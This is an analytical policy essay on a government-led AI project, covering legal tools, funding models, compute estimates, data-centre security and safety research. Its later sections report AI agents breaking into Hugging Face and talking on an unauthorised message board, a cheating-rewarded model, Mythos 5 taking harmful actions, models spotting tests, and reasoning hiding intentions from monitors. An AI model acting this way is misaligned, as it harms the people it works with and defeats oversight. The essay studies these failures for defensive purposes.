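The Act no longer lets the government seize property, and this is the main point on which it is misunderstood. The power to requisition was in Title II, which lapsed on 30 June 1953. Berg and Ho wrote that the Act lets the government requisition the means of generating energy, and they suggested taking electricity from plants near planned data centres in Texas and Pennsylvania. Without Title II, the government could not take a power station, let alone a laboratory. Under Title I it could still put its own orders for turbines first, and it might be able to direct some electricity by allocation, a power that agencies have rarely used.

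Lawyers could also argue about what counts as national defence. According to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, the original definition covered military and atomic energy production, military aid, stockpiling, space and "directly related activity". Congress has widened it since. A model for the Pentagon fits even the original definition, but one that mostly helps office workers write emails fits less easily. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to make developers report their largest training runs, which critics considered a stretch. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which left the legal question open.

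The Defense Production Act is not much use for directing research. A company can refuse a priority-rated order for something it does not supply. An official could probably get priority access to computing time that a company already sells, but making the company train a new kind of model, or stop training one, would be much harder to justify. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, so a programme meant to last ten years should have its own statute.

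### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the commission chose the wrong precedent. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They expect a secret, military project to destroy public trust in AI, as the association with bombs destroyed trust in nuclear power. They also think it would draw the United States into a contest to build power stations and data centres, which China is good at building. In their view, AGI will be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon", and the country that uses it best in its factories, hospitals and schools will gain the most.

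The Apollo programme, by contrast, was public and had civilian leaders. An AGI programme on that model would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it and pay for technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also build up national data and energy supplies, fund safety and security research, and use diplomacy to avoid provoking China.

An open programme modelled on Apollo suits the AI of 2025 better than the AI that advocates of a government-led programme fear. If a model could help someone kill millions of people, spreading it quickly through society is part of the danger. NASA could safely televise Apollo because nobody could copy a Saturn V rocket from the pictures. Apollo was also a race against a rival superpower, so a civilian agency and a friendly tone might not reassure Beijing much. Still, a programme could adopt Apollo's published budget and civilian leadership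 while keeping its model weights secure.

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, is a model for paying for results without taking over the companies. The government backed several vaccines that used three different technologies, and it paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. It also promised to buy doses, while the companies kept their vaccines. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but it had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses if its vaccine won authorisation, which it did about seven months after the programme began.

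A safety project could copy Operation Warp Speed by promising to pay for, for example, a tool that reliably detects tampering with an AI model. Several teams could try to build one, and the government would pay only for tools that passed an independent test. This arrangement suited vaccines because trials with tens of thousands of volunteers showed whether they worked, but alignment has no comparable test. The approach therefore suits secure hardware and other products that the government can specify in advance, but is a poor fit for alignment, the central scientific problem.

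### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho tried to work out how much computing a national project could assemble if money and political support were no obstacle. They published their estimate in July 2025 for the research group Epoch AI, and stressed that it was neither a prediction nor a recommendation. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, they write, which would be about $122 billion today. NASA's budget at the height of Apollo was about 0.8%, or $244 billion. (Chessen and Martell give about 0.4% a year for both programmes.) Starting from the Apollo figure, the calculation goes like this:

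1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of that goes on hardware.
2. Each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, the rate for Nvidia's H100 chip. Chips get 30% better value every year, so three years of spending buy as much as four years would at the starting price.
3. All the chips work on one training run for 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed. Simpler, less precise arithmetic then doubles the output.

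The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales in the United States and assumed that one project got most of the chips. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run known in mid-2025. In an earlier study, Epoch had expected runs of roughly this size only at the end of the decade.

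Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They did not expect power to be the bottleneck, because developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

Berg and Ho's figure for power looks too low. At the wattage they assume for H100 servers, 27 million chips would draw about 34 gigawatts before cooling. Newer, more efficient chips might halve that. Most of the remaining gap appears to come from counting electricity only for the 40% of capacity that does useful arithmetic, but chips also draw plenty of power while they wait for data. The project might well need more than the 8.8 gigawatts that Berg and Ho were counting on. It could spread the training over several sites, though that is harder.

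Berg and Ho give other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when the government most wanted them. A sudden rise in demand would push up prices. Engineers also have to run a series of smaller experiments before they risk a huge training run, and these experiments take time whatever the budget.

The two estimates agree closely because private companies were already on course to spend about as much as the Apollo programme did. Berg and Ho's projection of Nvidia's sales implied hardware spending of about $230 billion a year in the United States. A national project would mostly redirect chips that companies would have bought anyway.

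Private companies kept building data centres rapidly in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing or new investors. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. If the trend holds, the largest site will have the equivalent of about 5 million H100s by the end of 2027, roughly a fifth of what Berg and Ho imagined for a national project.

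This fits their estimate that pooling everyone's chips would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year, even without new money. The government's main advantage would be its power to combine what companies own and to get its orders filled first. If it only added $244 billion a year to the market, it would be bidding against Microsoft and Google for the same chips.

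A safety project could be much smaller. It needs enough compute to study the most capable models and test ways to control them, but not a record amount. An official who receives a request for an Apollo-sized budget should ask which experiments require it.

### The forecast and the events

Aschenbrenner expected the government project to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster to be built in record time. By early December 2026 none of this had happened, but the government had become much more involved in AI in other ways.

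The Genesis Mission, the White House's programme to use AI in science, only superficially resembles the predicted "Manhattan Project" for AI. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that officials have compared it with both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Its director, Darío Gil, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people talk too much about the AI: "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering."

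In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects in fields such as nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and fusion. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest will receive $60 million over three years to speed up nuclear plant construction. Most of the others are small. MeriTalk puts the money available at $293 million, or about $1 million per project if the department divided it equally, and the department can still cancel any selection before it pays. In October it awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). The researchers get access to companies' advanced models, so the government is a customer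 of the frontier developers.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the total commitment from more than 15 agencies at over $5 billion. Even if they spent all of it in one year, it would be about 2% of Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget. Some of the work is military, including faster design of nuclear weapon components, and the Pentagon planned to raise its contribution from just over $200 million in fiscal 2026 to more than $1.3 billion the next year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). But none of these announcements describes a plan to build AGI.

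Politicians and companies also argued about ownership for much of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported that by June, Trump administration officials were considering stakes too. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion. According to Avcioglu's account of that report, Sam Altman wanted other leading developers to contribute equal stakes to a public fund. One possible model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Hindustan Times adds that Anthropic suggested paying Americans a "digital dividend" from taxes on AI companies. CoinGape cites a source who said Anthropic had not discussed government ownership.

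According to Sen, President Trump said in October that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but he ruled out nationalising the leading developers. In late November he said of a stake in Nvidia, "Maybe I should do it". Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that Nvidia did not need the help.

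Adam Thierer opposes all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He argues that both substitute political decisions for the competition that shows which ideas work, and that officials would end up choosing which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

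Thierer's argument is strongest against a merged laboratory, which would leave officials to pick the technical approach. It is less persuasive against a 5% stake without a board seat, because the company would still make its own decisions. His warning that government control slows innovation will not persuade people who expect a catastrophe, since some of them want innovation to slow. If the aim is to share the wealth, his alternative of a tax is still a good one, because it does so without making the regulator a shareholder. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends", but those would have to be large to outweigh the conflict of interest.

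Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI. If a safety official delayed a release and this cut the company's value by 10%, the public fund would lose more than $4 billion. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the problem of regulatory conflicts as soon as the offer became known. A similar conflict already exists for chips. Since January 2026 the government has taken a share of the proceeds when it licenses certain sales of AI chips to China, and Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) estimates that share at 15% to 20%. Officials who should block a sale if it endangers national security now earn money for the Treasury by approving it. Sen reports that the president has an interest of his own, as his financial disclosures showed roughly 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September.

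Aschenbrenner was right that the government would start giving orders to frontier developers, and those developers have also signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. But none of the equity stakes under discussion would put the state in charge of a laboratory. Their supporters mostly want to share wealth or win political favour, whereas Aschenbrenner expected officials to take control out of fear. An act of Congress creating a single project, or an order moving researchers to a classified site, would be much better evidence for his forecast than another purchase of shares.

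### Signs of a badly chosen form

After a merger or a nationalisation, a programme's managers should first watch for staff departures, because researchers can resign even if the state takes over the chips and buildings. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within days. Managers should track how many of the few hundred people who know how to train a frontier model leave, and where they go. If many of them join foreign laboratories, the takeover is spreading the knowledge it should protect.

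If the state holds equity stakes in AI companies, the warning sign would be officials treating those companies differently from others. Auditors could compare how long officials delay models from companies the state partly owns with how long they delay models from other companies. They could also check whether officials consult the managers of the state's shares before making a safety decision.

Contract failures are harder to notice. A company might meet its obligations by providing last year's model and its second-best team, and officials might learn about a new capability from a press release. Binding orders have a similar weakness. If the government can block only releases, a developer may keep its most dangerous system in-house and use it to build the next one. If officials find this happening, they need inspectors inside the company or power over training as well as release.

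Priority ratings lose their value when too many orders have them. If every chip, cable and transformer for AI is rated DX, suppliers can no longer use the rating to tell which AI order matters most, and hospitals and shipyards wait longer for equipment.

A programme's goals can also outgrow its budget. During its first year, the Genesis Mission added goals that included doubling the country's research productivity and several aims in quantum computing. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft instead included about $468 million for Genesis work. Companies have promised $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to their models. Such gifts are welcome in a science programme, but a safety programme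 that depended on them would be relying on the companies it was supposed to check.

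## Protecting models and data centres from theft and sabotage

Advocates of a government-led programme put security first because whoever steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, gives an estimate of less than a cent per thousand words for running a model of that kind. A thief can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see how the model is then used. Theft would be especially serious if a safety project trained dangerous models to study them, as Hammond proposed, because the thief may want to use them.

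Protecting models from theft depends partly on protecting data centres from sabotage. If saboteurs put a data centre out of action, a programme racing to develop AI may have to move its work to a less secure site, where its model weights are easier to steal.

### RAND's five security levels

Frontier developers and their critics mostly discuss security in terms of five levels that RAND defined after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level adds measures to those of the level below.

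| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
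| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies | Limits built into hardware on how fast data can leave, four layers of defence |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers of defence |

RAND describes levels 1 to 4 as likely to stop the attackers in question, but says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it considered level 5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would keep out anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights and warned that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, since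 a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

Thiergart (2025) estimated in the conference talk *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and starting level 3, though some were well below that. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3, with a few measures from level 4. Anthropic, for example, allowed only approved programs to run and limited how fast data could leave its network. If these estimates are right, frontier developers can probably keep out criminals but not a determined foreign state. Outsiders can't easily check the estimates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

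Even a rating of level 3 may be too high. In April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day the company began a limited release. Attackers are improving. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that AI agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks on their own. A criminal gang with such agents may soon be able to do what only states could do when RAND drew up its levels, so a company that doesn't strengthen its defences will become less secure.

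### What Gladstone AI saw and what people told it

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year researching *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and executives, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they went with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals to inspect a data centre that housed a large technology company's AI computers.

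The authors saw uneven security at the site, with strict rules against some risks and almost nothing against others. They also watched a demonstration in which an attacker worked out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone.

Their most alarming finding is one former soldier's estimate that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable the $2 billion data centre. Its head of security said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Nobody tested the estimate, and the published version leaves out how the attack would work. The authors estimate that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which any owner of such a building should be willing to spend even without a test.

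Much of the rest depends on unnamed witnesses. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said managers had left them unrepaired for months. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes OpenAI's reply that the claims "appear outdated". The report's authors told Perrigo they had learned of one AI data centre where attackers stole intellectual property and another where an attempt to shut it down failed. Their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory relies on the judgement of former officials, which readers can't check.

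The broader conclusion that companies could not keep out a determined state has better support. Thiergart and *Closing the AI Security Gap* reached it separately. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than any gang.

*America's Superintelligence Project* recommends securing the laboratories before speeding up their research, since faster American progress would otherwise help China at least as much as the United States. It calls for new data centres on remote sites, American factories for critical parts, and a vetting system faster than the government's own. The National Security Agency would work directly with frontier developers, and intelligence agencies would regularly brief those developers on threats. The paper also proposes combining these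 measures with offensive operations against rival projects. It sets out what a national project would need without recommending for or against one.

### What to start first

The most detailed plan for level 5 is a draft published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. They concentrate on measures that a developer can't add quickly. Their aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could move to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

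A programme would need to protect at least six things. In rough order of how long the work takes, starting with the slowest, they are:

1. Chips. Chip makers have to build in security features at the design stage, which comes years before delivery. The draft standard asks for AI chips that decrypt a model's weights only inside the chip itself and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the server's main processor for some of this protection.
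2. Power. In 2025 a large gas plant took five to seven years to set up, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*, though its sources thought just over two years was possible without delays over permits and parts. Some electrical equipment has a waiting list of several years, so a programme should order spares early in case of sabotage.
3. Buildings. Construction can take well over a year. The most sensitive rooms need unbroken walls, shielding against signals that leak from equipment, and interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. Builders can't easily add these later.
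4. People. The draft standard has five grades of vetting and monitoring, depending on what a person can reach. Only people in the top grade may enter the most sensitive rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. A company needs time to recruit investigators and settle the legal questions.
5. Weights. Once the chips and rooms exist, the programme can keep its weights in an enclave, a small isolated network where only tested and approved code may run. Important operations need two people's approval.
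6. Algorithmic ideas. Managers can introduce need-to-know rules quickly. They should do so at once, because nobody can take back an idea that has leaked.

The enclave's last line of defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave it, which works because model weights are so large. If the weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries one gigabyte an hour, a thief who has beaten every other safeguard still needs 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, to copy them. Some of RAND's experts called such limits incredibly useful, while others thought they would do little except hinder legitimate work.

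Algorithmic ideas are hard to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An expert can explain some of these improvements to another in a ten-minute conversation. The main defence is to divide the work so that as few people as possible know the complete method. The highest level of security also requires on-site housing, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work on sensitive ideas. Computer security specialists doubted that some of the physical measures were worth the cost, while people from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential.

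The draft standard leaves some problems unsolved. Training data has to come from outside, and nobody can reliably detect data that a skilled adversary has altered to plant a hidden flaw in the model. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model as a possible insider threat, but they leave specific measures against it to later versions. They do not know whether a company can vet people well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between sites. If nobody can secure such a link, developers may be unable to split a training run across several sites, which was a possible answer to the power shortage.

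The Task Force is now building mock security level 5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

### A site that takes longer to build than its lead lasts

A hypothetical country has a 12-month lead and expects to train a dangerously capable model in two years. A secure site would take 30 months: six for design and permits, 18 for construction, and six for inspection and moving in. At an ordinary site, a rival has a 5% chance each month of stealing the weights. Retrofitting the existing building would cut that to 2%. These numbers are illustrative.

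If work starts today, the secure site will open six months after the programme needs it. The programme can either wait and lose half its lead, or train at the ordinary site and accept a 26% risk of theft over those six months (1 − 0.95⁶).

| Work on the site starts | Gap before it opens | Lead left if training waits | Risk of theft if training goes ahead | The same risk after a retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
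| Today | 6 months | 6 months | 26% | 11% |
| In a year | 18 months | None | 60% | 30% |

In the first row, going ahead gives a longer average lead than waiting, though the average doesn't account for what a thief might do with the model. A 74% chance of keeping a 12-month lead is worth about nine months, whereas waiting guarantees six. If the country starts work on the site a year late, it has no good choice.

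The official therefore has to commit the money before anyone knows whether the model will be dangerous. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that the spending wouldn't be wasted even if superintelligence were decades away, because customers would still want the computing power. That is true of the chips and power stations, but few customers would pay extra for shielded walls.

### Old buildings, foreign parts and foreign researchers

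In the example, a retrofit is worth having even though it never makes the building fully secure. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, several teams have studied upgrading existing data centres to the highest security level and preliminarily concluded that it can't be done. Edouard Harris warned Perrigo that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets". *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests reducing the problem by starting with the most dangerous models that developers use internally. A programme could put those in a new, fairly small secure site and leave public models where they are. Level 5 isolation would make it very difficult to offer public models anyway, because customers need an internet connection to use them.

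Replacing foreign parts in American data centres would take years. China makes many of the components, and some have no other supplier. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the control chips that supervise servers. A former intelligence official told the Harris brothers that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the finished building. Inspecting parts on arrival helps but isn't enough against a country that makes so many of them.

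Thiergart argues that there is no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so developers need other safeguards that work even if some parts are compromised. A reasonable compromise would be to replace parts that contain software or control other equipment first, and to buy from several suppliers in the meantime. Waiting for an entirely domestic data centre could lose more of the lead than using foreign parts would put at risk.

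A programme could lose many of its best people through strict vetting. A senior researcher told the Harris brothers that well over half of the researchers at frontier laboratories were born abroad, and that many were Chinese citizens. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, China's security services pressure these citizens through relatives in China. But excluding them would slow the programme, and some might take their knowledge to a rival.

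Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. Refugees such as Fermi and Szilard were central to the wartime bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, was also a refugee, but Theodore Hall, who did the same, was born in New York. It makes more sense to vet people according to what they can access, as the draft standard does. Reducing the number of people with access also helps. Some of RAND's experts thought that at most a few dozen people should be able to access the weights, though others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. Researchers who can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it don't need the strictest vetting.

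Thiergart says that American security clearances take too long for AI companies, that the usual compartmentalisation of information would slow research too much, and that hardly any engineers want to move to the desert. The Harris brothers suspect that many engineers would put up with it because they see superintelligence as a calling. Nobody will know who is right until a programme tries. It could start with a small team of volunteers at a secure site and see how much work they get done before moving everyone else.

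### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The secrecy that protects models can also hide mistakes. One former researcher told the Harris brothers that laboratories were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. If a programme adds official secrecy to this pressure, an engineer who thinks a safety test is worthless may have nobody to tell. The missing passages in *America's Superintelligence Project* create a milder form of the same problem, because the public cannot check its claims about the most serious weaknesses.

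A programme can keep its weights and training methods secret while publishing its security level, serious incidents and safety test results. It can also give a few outside inspectors full clearance and let them report to someone other than its director. Even Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who write about how to keep secrets, include whistleblower protection from the second of their five levels upwards. Each inspector is another person who could leak, but that risk is small compared with the danger of a laboratory that nobody outside can correct.

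### Signs that security is failing

A year without a detected break-in is weak evidence of security because, as RAND points out, the most capable hackers usually remain undiscovered for years. The best test is to hire people to attack the programme and see whether anyone notices. Managers should also track how many people can reach the weights, how many copies exist and how long known flaws go unrepaired. If any of these numbers keeps rising, people are probably bending the security rules for convenience.

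Researchers who find the secure system too slow may discuss their work on personal phones or test ideas on ordinary laptops. Punishing them won't help much unless the programme also gives them better tools. If a rival suddenly uses several unpublished methods, investigators should suspect a leak, although scientists can reach the same idea independently. Longer waits for Chinese transformers and generators may also be a warning sign. *America's Superintelligence Project* predicts that China would quietly divert these parts to its own data centres, and that Americans would blame ordinary shipping problems.

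### Whether security hardens a race

Everyone the Harris brothers asked agreed that a rival could spot a secure programme by its power consumption, but the rival couldn't see what was happening inside it. Foreign intelligence officers might well assume that a huge guarded site in the countryside was for weapons, so a programme set up to protect safety research could make the race worse.

The proposal for offensive operations makes this objection much stronger. The Harris brothers argue that defences alone are not enough, so security has to include disrupting Chinese AI projects from the first day. They accept that this could lead to escalation, but think that building superintelligence would provoke China anyway. Still, attacking a rival's laboratories gives that rival another reason to attack back. An official can leave out the attacks and adopt only the vetting, the enclaves and the shielded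 rooms, which threaten no one.

How much protection a country needs also depends on whether it is racing to build superintelligence, according to a footnote in *America's Superintelligence Project* that credits Dan Hendrycks. A country in a race might never recover from losing its main data centre. If both sides were only trying to stop each other from building superintelligence, the loss would matter much less, because the owner could keep a spare copy of the weights somewhere safe and rebuild.

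## Research on making powerful AI safe

A guarded site makes AI safer only if the people inside it find something out. Samuel Hammond, in his 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, gave his safety project five functions:

1. Coordination. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on common safety rules. Hammond hoped this would cool the race between them.
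2. Secure computing. The government would build its own data centres with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks.
3. Compulsory research. Companies would have to work together on alignment, and to train and test risky models at the secure sites.
4. Access for outsiders. Academics would be able to study the insides of large models, which few of them could do at the time.
5. Government computing. Agencies could train models on sensitive data without handing it to a company, which would also be a hedge against corporate power.

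The Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee the project, and company heads would have to join. Their first job would be to sort AI research into three tiers, much as biologists sort laboratories by the germs they handle.

| Tier | What belongs in it | What companies have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Work that uses or extends existing large models, including nearly all commercial products | Nothing new |
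| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the best of the time | Disclose plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, keep the weights private |
| Red | The largest training runs, and research that could make models more dangerous | Work only in government data centres, under official supervision |

Hammond suggested setting the boundaries by training compute, with thresholds that officials would lower whenever training methods became more efficient. The disclosure rules would cover every AI company under American jurisdiction.

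Compute would have been a poor guide to an experiment's risk in July 2026. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model used in the attack had been rewarded in training for some forms of cheating, and the tests ran with reduced safeguards. Officials would need to classify experiments by the model's capabilities and which safeguards are off, as well as by its size.

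### Building dangerous models early

Companies train models they can sell, so Hammond expected them to leave many kinds of AI unexplored. If the government trained these itself, including dangerous ones, it would learn what AI could do years before anyone could profit from it.

He thought several billion dollars would be enough for this. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, enough for 120 such training runs. He called $24 billion pocket change for the US government, a sixth of what it had lost to unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic.

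In 2023, several billion dollars could plausibly have put a government ahead of the AI companies. Two years later, Berg and Ho's projection implied spending of $230 billion a year on American AI hardware, nearly ten times Hammond's Manhattan Project figure, so several billion would no longer be enough. It would still pay for a lot of research on models that the companies have already trained, and studying existing models also avoids creating a new danger.

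Hammond offered his project as an alternative to a pause. He thought AGI was coming unless the whole world cracked down on AI research, and he considered such a crackdown implausible because training kept getting cheaper. He argued that strict licensing would hamper open-source researchers while criminals kept using the models they already had. He chose the Manhattan Project as his example because its scientists had tried to master the atomic bomb rather than slow its development.

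The project might create the danger it was meant to study. The Salon essay, which proposed a similar project, warned that a safety project would have to stay focused on safety or it would also speed up AI development. In August 2026, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* compared AI development to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to learn about them, and complained that the US government had funded those experiments without adequate safeguards.

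Hammond conceded that his project might create a superintelligence directly. He preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions, where researchers might detect an unfriendly system while it was misbehaving. If alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, he wrote, either everyone will die anyway or the project will produce strong reasons to shut down AI development.

The "dead anyway" argument holds only if somebody else would soon have built the same system. But Hammond's project was meant to build it years early, so a fatal accident would deprive the world of those years and of any chance to use them to agree on a halt. The second half of his reply is stronger, because politicians who ignore forecasts might well act on a documented near-disaster in a government laboratory. They would be more likely to act if they had agreed beforehand what evidence would make them stop, but Hammond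 didn't propose what that evidence should be.

### Measuring how hard alignment is

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a diagram with five levels of difficulty for alignment, from trivial to impossible, with the Apollo programme in the middle. Experts disagree about which level is right. *How hard a problem is alignment* points out that clear evidence for the Apollo level would justify far more funding, since Apollo cost roughly $200 billion in today's money and rich countries could afford that again.

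Researchers can look for such evidence by putting models in situations where they would gain by misbehaving, counting how often they do, and checking whether the rate falls from one generation to the next. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise the computers around it during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when researchers added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. A rate measured in one setting may therefore be badly wrong for the same model in another.

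OpenAI also found that, before the incident, its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the exercise. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Much of the trouble therefore began where agents had no honest way to succeed and had not learned to give up. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

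Realistic tests are difficult to build because models often recognize them as tests. Anthropic recreated one of its July incidents, which had involved Claude Mythos 5, and ran two newer models through it. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates the company found concerning. Each time they did so, they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might therefore behave well in a real environment, but Mythos 5 had mistaken the real internet for a simulation and gone ahead with harmful actions.

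### Studying models' inner workings

Interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a model. Researchers use it to learn why a model does something and, ideally, to spot a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Hammond hoped that government data centres would employ many of them, because the work was slow and few people outside the companies had access to large models.

The field was at an early stage when Hammond wrote. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The explanations worked well for only about 1,000 of them, partly because many neurons do several jobs at once. Hammond noted that companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that were easier to understand but performed worse. Funding such models is a good use of public money, since the public would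 benefit even if nobody bought them.

By August 2026 OpenAI was using a less ambitious method in its daily work. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it produces and refer anything suspicious to automated investigators. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. That seems a modest increase compared with the risk of a catastrophe. But a classifier can recognise a suspicious pattern without explaining it, and it may miss kinds of misbehaviour it was not trained to detect.

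Monitors can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Engineers had already used lessons from the incident to improve these monitors, so this was not a blind test.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match its actual goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning. A programme can use written reasoning as evidence while it remains available, but should keep checking it against the model's actions and internal activity.

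### Training flawed models on purpose

Medical researchers give mice a disease to study it. AI researchers similarly study "model organisms", models that they deliberately train to have a flaw. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* made the case for this in 2023, when there was almost no strong evidence about AI systems that trick the people training them. It proposed producing such failures in the laboratory to learn how they arise and which remedies work.

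A researcher can make a fairly ordinary change to a model's training and see what happens, or can train the model directly to have the dangerous trait. *Three types of model organism* likens direct training to gain-of-function research, so the Examiner's complaint is a fairly strong objection to it.

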